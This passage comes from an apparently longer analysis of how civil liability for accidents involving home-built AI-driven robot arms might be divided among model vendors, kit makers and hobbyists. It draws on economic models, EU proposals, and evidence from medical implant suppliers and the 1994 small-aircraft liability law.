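Governments can also set minimum safety standards, which may bind one company in the chain but not another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. The paper finds that a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than having no standard.

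An example with made-up numbers, using the simplest version of their model, shows how. Each unit of safety brings in €4 million, which the two companies share equally. Each company's cost, in millions of euros, is the square of the number of units it adds. Without a standard, each company adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product then has two units of safety, and each company makes €3 million.

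Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.8 units of safety. The developer can stop investing in safety and collect half of €7.2 million, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist spends €3.24 million and keeps only €0.36 million, which is still better than leaving the market. The product has 1.8 units of safety instead of two.

If the regulator instead requires 1.1 units from the developer and 2.2 from the specialist's finished product, each company adds 1.1 units. The product is safer than it would be without regulation, and each company makes about €3.2 million. Both gain because an unregulated company ignores the half of the revenue that its safety work earns for the other.

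The model is about standards rather than damages, but it suggests that if the law dealt only with firms that sell complete robot arms, AI model vendors could leave safety to those firms. Hobbyists would then download the same AI models, with no firm in between to add the missing safeguards.

The backfiring effect may not be general. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analysed a market in which one model provider serves several competing firms and found that a minimum standard at either level increased safety investment. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to a simplified cost function and the lack of competition between specialists. In Tsoy's model, the provider may invest too little without regulation because others receive part of the benefit. Strict standards may also reduce the provider's profits so much that it leaves the market.

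In Tsoy's main economic model, only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents. Making the provider liable has a similar result, because the provider can pass its liability on through the fee it charges for access. This suggests that who is liable matters less when companies rent an AI model under negotiated terms. But Tsoy's model leaves out injuries to strangers, and a hobbyist who downloads a free AI model pays no fee that the provider could adjust.

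### Contracts, free models and interaction failures

Suppliers that deal with each other can correct a bad rule by contract. Suppose a court divides every €100,000 loss equally between a kit maker and a model vendor, and only the vendor can add a €300 safeguard that would reduce each firm's expected liability by €250. The vendor has no reason to pay for the safeguard alone, because it would spend €300 to save €250. If the kit maker contributes €100, both firms are better off, because the vendor spends €200 and the kit maker €100 to save €250 each.

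Suppliers whose products a hobbyist combines have no contract with each other, and a model vendor may not even know which robot arms run its model. The allocation of liability therefore matters more for self-assembled systems than for factory-made ones, because the suppliers cannot correct a poor allocation by contract.

A vendor that gives its model away has no sales revenue to cover damages. If it owed the full loss in the worked example, each arm would cost it €800 even with the safeguard. It could start charging, rent out the model instead of publishing it, forbid its use on robots, or withdraw it. Withdrawing the model would be the right decision only if hobbyists valued it at less than €800 each, but the vendor has little reason to consider that value because it doesn't receive it.

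Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for general-purpose models partly because negligence takes better account of benefits the developer does not capture. Under negligence, a vendor that adds the safeguard spends €300 and owes nothing more. However, guests injured in the remaining accidents have to look elsewhere for compensation.

The cost of a safeguard also grows differently for a free model than for a kit. Training a model to stop near faces might cost €300,000 once, however many people download it. That is €300 per arm for 1,000 arms but €3 per arm for 100,000. The more popular the model, the more clearly its vendor is the cheapest cost avoider. But a volunteer whose model becomes popular may have no more money than before, and damages would have little effect on someone without assets.

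Interaction failures create a different problem, which putting more of the suppliers' money at stake does not solve. Suppose late camera images cause €200 of expected loss per arm. The control program's developer could prevent this for €20 by measuring the delay and stopping the arm. The model vendor could prevent it for €30 by training the model to stop when the images look old. Even if each owed only half the loss, each would have €100 at stake, much more than it would cost either of them to prevent the accidents.

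But neither gains anything by acting if the other already has. The author may leave the problem to the vendor while the vendor leaves it to the author, or both may solve it, which wastes €30. And if the law counts neither part as defective, neither faces liability for failing to act. A technical standard can settle who acts by assigning the task to the program, as the FDA's rules do for insulin pumps and the controllers that command them. Liability then has a clearer role, because the author pays if it fails to do the task.

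### One operator who pays first

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the injured person. The operator is the party that controls the system and benefits economically from it. The operator would pay first and could then seek recourse from other companies in the supply chain. Its only defences would be an extraordinary outside event and perhaps totally reckless behaviour by the victim.

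The European Parliament had proposed something similar in 2020, combining strict liability for high-risk systems with compulsory insurance. Its proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses. Bertolini objects to the caps because the same amount may be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car crash with several victims.

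Bertolini mainly criticizes the 2020 text for allowing several operators to be jointly and severally liable. A court must find parties liable before it can hold them jointly and severally liable, and in many AI accidents it cannot tell who is liable. In the quail-hunting case, both hunters had been careless in the same way, but an AI accident is more like finding a man dead in the forest without knowing whether a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch killed him. If every possible operator had to pay regardless, each would buy insurance against accidents it could not prevent, and users would pay for all of these policies.

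A single operator would make the guest's claim much simpler. The operator could also combine its losses from one fault into a single claim against the supplier, as an insurer can when it sees the same model in many accidents.

But the hobbyist's arm has no such operator. The hobbyist controls the arm but makes no money from it, and the arm is unlikely to count as high-risk. Bertolini also advises against a separate regime for all other AI systems, because its limits would be too vague. If the law named the hobbyist as operator anyway, nobody would take precautions and the guest would go mostly uncompensated, which is the worst result in the worked example. Gerhard Wagner objects that strict liability for users relieves the companies that control the safety features, and his objection applies fully here.

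A legislator could instead name a supplier as the operator of a home-built system, for example the company whose guide tells buyers which program and model to install. That company would then have a strong reason to test the combination, but also a reason to stop publishing guides, so the rule would need a fallback operator, such as the author of the control program.

Nothing like this is close to becoming law. Bertolini wanted to turn the draft AI Liability Directive into a strict liability regime, but the European Commission has formally withdrawn that draft, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*.

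### A shared enterprise

Another idea is to treat the suppliers of a system as one enterprise and make all of them liable for its accidents. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested this for companies that cooperate in supplying parts of a "commercial and technological unit". The injured person would have to show that one of the parts caused the harm, but not which one. The idea also has some support in American law. Sharkey quotes a California ruling that component makers are "an integral part of the overall producing and marketing enterprise".

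The rule would solve the guest's problem when experts put the odds at 40, 35 and 25 per cent, because all three suppliers would be jointly liable for the full sum. Its effect on care depends on how the suppliers then divide the loss. If each bears a third, the €300 safeguard saves its supplier only about €167, so the supplier leaves it out. Companies that really cooperate can agree to share the cost, since the safeguard saves them €500 in total.

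Strangers cannot make that agreement, and Bertolini's objection about everyone insuring against everything applies to them too. A shared enterprise therefore makes sense for a kit maker and a model vendor that market their products together, but much less sense for three companies whose only connection is that one hobbyist downloaded or bought something from each. Companies might also avoid joint marketing, and the joint testing that goes with it, to stay out of the enterprise.

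### A safe harbour for suppliers who meet standards

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Hyperdimensional suggests one for AI developers that follow industry best practices for security and risk. Developers could still depart from those practices and rely on insurance, which would leave room for new ideas. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating AI companies from tort claims when users misuse their models. It also considers a weaker version, in which courts would presume that the company took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

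For self-assembled systems, the condition could be meeting a standard for the connections between parts that covers, for example, late camera images and record-keeping. A supplier that met the standard would still be liable for defects in its own part but not for interaction failures. A small supplier would then know in advance what it has to do, which is hard to determine under current law.

In the worked example, a safe harbour works like liability for omitting the safeguard. The supplier takes only the precautions on the list, so it adds the €50 lock only if the standard's writers think of it. The guest gets nothing from a supplier that complied. A presumption that the injured person can rebut would keep some pressure on suppliers to do more, but would give them less certainty.

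Such protection may not last. A reader of Hyperdimensional's essay pointed out that carmakers already follow detailed international standards for software and AI, yet American manufacturers complain that people still sue them. The essay concedes that definitions limiting liability have tended to erode over time.

Requiring records in return for protection would help with a disagreement between Sharkey and Ramakrishnan about how liability affects safety information. Sharkey expects lawsuits to reveal it. She gives the example of prescription drugs, where suits reveal hazards that regulators missed and the threat of suits keeps manufacturers monitoring their products. She thinks product liability could do the same for AI until regulators know enough to write good rules. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage the leading AI developers from investigating poorly understood risks, because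 what they find may become evidence against them. He therefore wants government or independent experts to make sure developers investigate.

Liability rules could plausibly discourage or encourage record-keeping. Lawsuits expose what a company has written down, which gives it a reason to write less. A supplier has a much stronger reason to keep records if it loses its protection without them.

### Compulsory insurance or a fund

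People with few assets rarely buy liability insurance voluntarily. As Shavell explains, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium covering losses they would never have had to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that lawmakers have to make insurance compulsory for such people, and cites studies of environmental damage in which compulsory insurance improved results.

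Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can see what they do. Suppose the builder in the worked example is strictly liable and must insure against the full €100,000. An insurer that cannot see precautions charges everyone about €1,000 per arm. The builder has no reason to do the check and, with none of its own money at stake in an accident, may be even less careful than an uninsured builder. The guest gets paid, but the total cost stays at €1,000.

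If the insurer can see the precautions, it can lower the premium by €300 for a builder who does the check and by €500 for an arm with the safeguard. The builder then gains from doing the check and from paying €300 more for the safer arm. The total cost falls to €600, the lowest possible, even though the builder has only €20,000, and none of the five liability rules achieves this.

An insurer could see the precautions if the control program recorded which model was running and whether the builder had done the check. The records needed to find the cause of an accident would therefore also help set the premium.

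Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also keep people with few assets out of a worthwhile activity. Requiring insurance is less of a barrier than requiring people to own enough to cover the worst case. In an example from his earlier paper, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars but about $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude someone who could easily afford the average loss.

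Inspectors cannot check whether every hobbyist has an insurance policy, so it would be easier to require the seller of a kit to include one. Hay and Spier remark that making manufacturers liable already amounts to selling the product with an insurance policy. An actual policy would still pay if the seller went bankrupt, but the seller would have to price it without knowing which model the buyer will install.

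A fund could pay guests when nobody else does. Some American states have had such funds for people injured in car accidents, with contributions from car insurers. A levy on robot arms could finance a similar fund, which would pay even when nobody can tell which part failed. The levy would give suppliers a reason to improve safety only if it were lower for safer arms, for example €500 for an arm with the safeguard and €1,000 for one without it. But someone would have to measure how much risk each safeguard removes, and a levy on sales would collect nothing from free models.

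### The case against wider liability

Hyperdimensional also makes a broader case against liability, arguing that American innovation has often come from industries that the law shielded from tort claims. Its examples are COVID vaccines, rocket launches, phone towers, internet communications and, most importantly, software. It compares the present system to a casino in which a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums.

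The casino comparison is fair for people hurt by home-built robots, since the outcome depends so much on which part failed and who supplied it. The innovation argument is less convincing, because a shield from lawsuits doesn't have to leave victims with nothing. The United States paired its legal protection for COVID vaccine makers with a public compensation programme, and a shield for suppliers of free robot models could include a compensation fund.

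Some of the economic models support part of the case against liability. Liability may cause suppliers to leave the market, careful customers to stop buying, and companies to investigate fewer risks. These arguments are strongest against strict liability for general-purpose AI models that people download for free and use in thousands of ways. They are weaker for a company that sells a kit with one main use, because the company can test the combinations it recommends and add the cost to its price.

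A more basic objection is that damages may not influence suppliers much. Bertolini sees no evidence that European product liability has increased investment in safety, and instead credits product safety rules and companies' concern for their reputation. Bertolini therefore defends the single operator as a way to compensate victims and save legal costs rather than to prevent accidents. If Bertolini is right, the five rules differ much less in total cost than the worked example suggests, and the choice between them mainly determines whether the guest gets paid.

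## What happened when suppliers' liability rose or fell

Bertolini's doubt that damages influence suppliers is hard to test, because liability rules seldom change for one group of companies but not for a similar one. Two American episodes come close to such a change. Around 1990, patients began suing the companies that sold raw materials to makers of medical implants. In 1994, Congress ended most lawsuits against the makers of older small aircraft. Economists have measured what happened to new implants in the first case and to accidents in the second.

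### Five cents' worth of plastic

For decades the chemical company DuPont sold polymers, the materials plastics are made of, to implant makers. It told them that it did not make the materials for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgement. The component parts doctrine seemed to protect DuPont from liability for these sales.

Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s, made its implants with a DuPont polymer. Surgeons considered the implants the best available until they began to break up inside patients. After Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, patients turned to DuPont, which could pay, and filed 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand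 dollars from the implants in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, meaning those that stay in the body for more than 30 days. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992, as patients sued over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that still sold wanted customers to promise to cover their legal losses and to prove in advance that they had the money or insurance to do so.

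Galasso and Luo used patents to measure the effect on new implants. They studied 46,645 American medical device patents, applied for between 1985 and 1995, in 2,696 narrow technical categories. They counted a category as an implant category if at least 80 per cent of its patents concerned implants. They compared these categories with the rest of the medical device industry, leaving out jaw and breast implants because patients and makers had their own reasons to hold back from those.

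Before 1990, an implant category averaged about half a patent a year fewer than other device categories. If that gap had stayed the same, implant categories would have averaged 1.54 patents a year from 1990 on. They averaged 0.56 fewer, or 36 per cent less. The gap began to widen only in 1990 and kept growing as more suppliers left the market.

Patients might have lost confidence in implants generally, or implant makers might have feared lawsuits against themselves. Either would also have affected foreign companies that sold implants in the United States, but those companies could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. American firms' implant patenting fell relative to that of foreign firms, which suggests the shortage of materials was a cause. Applications to the FDA fell too, by about half for high-risk implants relative to other high-risk devices. Device companies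 of every size patented less, although the six largest cut back less than the others, perhaps because they could afford to insure their suppliers.

The suppliers' own research did not decline. Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall relative to other chemicals, even at DuPont. Sales of polymers for implants were only 0.005 per cent of what suppliers earned from other industries, so abandoning implants gave them no reason to invent fewer materials. Similarly, a large AI company could forbid the use of its models on robots without doing any less research, so counting the models it develops would not measure what robot builders had lost.

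### The 1998 law that shielded suppliers

Congress responded in August 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. In the Act's findings, which are in the U.S. Code, Congress acknowledged that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable. Suppliers had still stopped selling, partly because of the cost of defending themselves.

Under the U.S. Code's *Liability of biomaterials suppliers*, a supplier is liable for harm from an implant only if:

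- it also made the implant;
- it also sold the implant;
- its material did not match the contract, or specifications that it had published or accepted, and this caused the harm.

A supplier can ask the court at the start of the case to dismiss the claims against it, and the court then suspends nearly all evidence gathering until it rules. The patient normally has to sue the implant's maker as well. A supplier can also be liable if it shares ownership or control with an implant maker that cannot pay, so a chemical company cannot avoid liability by putting its implant business into a subsidiary with no assets. The Act does not cover claims over the silicone in breast implants.

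Implant patenting by American firms caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because the difference between the years before and after it is only borderline statistically significant and implant makers were also finding new suppliers and offering them better protection. They cite a 2016 article that counted five cases in which suppliers had relied on the Act, and the suppliers won all five.

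DuPont's experience suggests that a defence that succeeds at trial can still be too expensive to rely on. A vendor that gives a model away faces a similar problem, because a single lawsuit can cost more than the model will ever earn. An early ruling on whether the component parts doctrine applies may therefore matter as much to the vendor as a favourable one.

However, the 1998 rule would work badly for consumer-assembled systems. An implant patient can still sue the implant's maker, which had to show the FDA that the device was safe. If a hobbyist's robot arm hits a guest because camera images arrive late, even though every part meets its specification, a similar law would release all the suppliers at the start of the lawsuit and leave the guest able to sue only the hobbyist. Suppliers could also avoid liability by publishing specifications too vague to breach.

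### Whether the missing implants would have been good ones

Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year in benefits. They offer this figure only as an illustration, because it does not fully count the injuries that some of the missing devices would have caused. Patenting fell for both frequently and rarely cited inventions, so the suppliers' withdrawal did not remove only poor ideas. But citations measure influence rather than safety, and surgeons had also admired Vitek's implant before it was found to harm patients.

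In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied device companies that faced lawsuits themselves, combining data on lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical device firms. They found that the sued firms introduced fewer new products, and so did other firms selling the same type of device. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the firms did not patent less. Litigation may keep products off the market while research continues. An AI company under similar pressure might keep training models for robots but publish fewer of them.

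Liability does not always reduce innovation, according to two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo describe. In the 1980s, large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. And when states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, companies there patented fewer medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer ones.

Galasso and Luo expect a large negative effect mainly where a big supplier earns most of its money elsewhere, many of its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the harm is too unpredictable to cover in a contract. They name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. The description fits a company with a general-purpose AI model quite well, since home-built robots are a tiny part of its business and their builders cannot pay damages. It does not fit a company that sells only robot arms, because that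 company could escape the risk only by closing.

### Aircraft more than 18 years old

Small aircraft last for decades, and before 1994 a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over any aircraft it had ever built. Under the U.S. Congress's *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, nobody can sue the manufacturer over an accident that happens more than 18 years after it delivered the aircraft to the first buyer or a dealer. The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not on scheduled passenger flights. A new part that someone adds or fits as a replacement has its own 18-year period. Claims remain possible in four situations:

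- the manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA about safety, or withheld required information from it;
- the injured person was on board to receive emergency medical treatment;
- the injured person was not on board;
- the manufacturer gave a written warranty that still applies.

The guest at the table is like a person on the ground who is hurt in a plane crash, having taken no part in the flight. Congress preserved that person's right to sue even in the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which it passed to rescue aircraft manufacturers.

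According to AVweb's *GARA*, the Act moved lawsuits towards pilots, mechanics and the makers of parts that wear out. A part that owners replace every ten years never reaches the Act's 18-year limit, so its maker is always exposed to lawsuits. The same would be true of a control program that its author replaces every few months. AVweb also describes a federal appeals court ruling that a flight manual is part of the aircraft, so revising the manual can restart the 18 years. If a similar rule applied to robot kits, a company might hesitate to correct a confusing step in its assembly instructions.

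### What owners did when they could no longer sue

Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. It is normally hard to measure in product liability, because a change in the law affects makers and users at once. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) separates the two effects by using the age of aircraft. A manufacturer had settled an aircraft's design long before it was eighteen years old, so any sudden change at that age after 1994 must have come from its owner or pilot.

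The study followed a sample of 20,000 American aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and controlled for each aircraft's age, model, year of manufacture and use. It also included several checks of the result.

| Comparison | Change in the yearly chance of an accident |
| --- | --- |
| Aircraft over and under 18, before and after the Act | 11.2 per cent lower |
| Aircraft that turned 18 after the Act | 11.6 per cent lower |
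| Aircraft aged 17 and 19 only | About 15 per cent lower, but not statistically significant |
| The same test with a pretend law in 1987 | Slightly higher, not statistically significant |

The estimate for all aircraft depends somewhat on the assumed effect of age on accidents. It is 19 per cent if that effect is linear, but 10 to 12 per cent under more flexible assumptions. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gives the published version's figure as 13.6 per cent.

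Some of the reduction came from less flying. Owners kept about 5 per cent fewer of the affected aircraft in active use and cut night flying, which was never common, by about two thirds. To study whether owners and pilots also took more care, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone, reasoning that these happen to careful and careless owners more or less at random. After the Act, pilots in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan, and their aircraft were more likely to have been inspected within the past year.

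The results on serious accidents are less settled. The 2008 version found a decline only in minor accidents, and the size of that decline, nearly 100 per cent, is implausible. The same paper estimates that the Act prevented about 58 deaths a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell in proportion to the rest. Marginal Revolution reports that the published version found declines in both minor and major accidents that involved no mechanical failure. This makes more sense, since pilots can do most to prevent those accidents.

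Owners had two reasons to be more careful. They could no longer claim from the manufacturer if they were hurt, and passengers now had more reason to sue them. The study does not separate these effects, and the difference matters for a hobbyist with a robot arm. If a law shielded suppliers, an injured guest would mainly sue the hobbyist, but a hobbyist with only €20,000 to lose would feel little of that extra pressure. Someone whose AI agent deletes their own files is more like the pilot, because they bear the loss themselves, and they might respond by keeping a backup.

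Pilots also knew what the law had taken away, because their own associations had lobbied for the law in order to bring manufacturers back, whereas few hobbyists know whether a model's publisher is liable to them. Helland and Tabarrok warn against generalising from aviation, where regulation is strict and owners can get plenty of safety information.

The study was designed to exclude any effect on the aircraft themselves, so it cannot show whether the threat of lawsuits had made them safer. It also does not show whether manufacturers took less care in designing aircraft after 1994, knowing that their liability would end after 18 years.

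### From factory aircraft to kits

American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1979, about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. Meanwhile, kit aircraft became more popular. By 1999, the number of registered home-built aircraft had risen by 600 per cent since the 1970s, AVweb reports.

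Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame liability for almost all of the decline in factory production of aircraft. They found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, which reduced sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. Owners kept old aircraft longer, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built aircraft, which crash more often.

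Attributing a 90 per cent fall to liability leaves almost nothing for other causes to explain, and there were several. AVweb lists the loss of tax breaks for companies that owned aircraft, higher labour and production costs, and FAA rules that encouraged home building. A severe recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s also made expensive machines harder to sell on credit. By AVweb's figures, production had already fallen to 2,600 aircraft by 1983.

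After 1994, Cessna and Piper resumed production, as one would expect if liability had been a large part of the problem. Output never came close to its 1979 level, which suggests that other causes mattered too. But the Act still left manufacturers liable for the first 18 years of every new aircraft's life, so a buyer in 1995 was still paying for much of the risk. Liability was probably a major cause of the decline, but nobody has produced a convincing figure for its share.

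The move to kits shows a risk of making integrators strictly liable. In the earlier worked example, a supplier that had to cover accidents and add the safeguard would charge €700 more per arm. If an uninsured kit seller did not raise its price, building the arm at home would become €700 cheaper relative to buying it finished. Some buyers would end up with an arm that nobody had tested as a whole, from a seller that could not pay for an injury. The European Directive reduces this risk by also applying to commercial kit sellers, but it cannot make an insolvent one pay.

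### Software, drones and AI models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study for software, drones or AI models. There also appears to be no research on whether insurers' AI exclusions have changed what suppliers do, or on how often AI companies alter, delay or withhold releases because of liability. Predictions on these questions have to rest on theory and on evidence from implants and aircraft.

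Software is easier to copy than implant materials. DuPont could end its part in the implant business by refusing orders, but if a vendor deletes its model from a website, every existing copy keeps working, only without further fixes. A hobbyist can also find another model in minutes, while implant makers had few other suppliers and found it slow and costly to replace a material. If liability drove away the vendors that do the most testing, the number of robot arms might hardly change, but more of them would run models from volunteers or from companies that nobody can sue.

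Researchers could use the new European rules to study how liability affects suppliers. From 9 December 2026, the Directive covers models that companies release commercially but not those from volunteers and most university groups. Researchers could compare how many robot models each group publishes before and after that date, how much safety testing accompanies them, and how many licences begin to forbid use near people or in the EU. AI is changing so fast that the law's effect would be hard to isolate, though both groups would face the same changes. Researchers could not yet compare injuries, because there is no register of home-built robots or their accidents.
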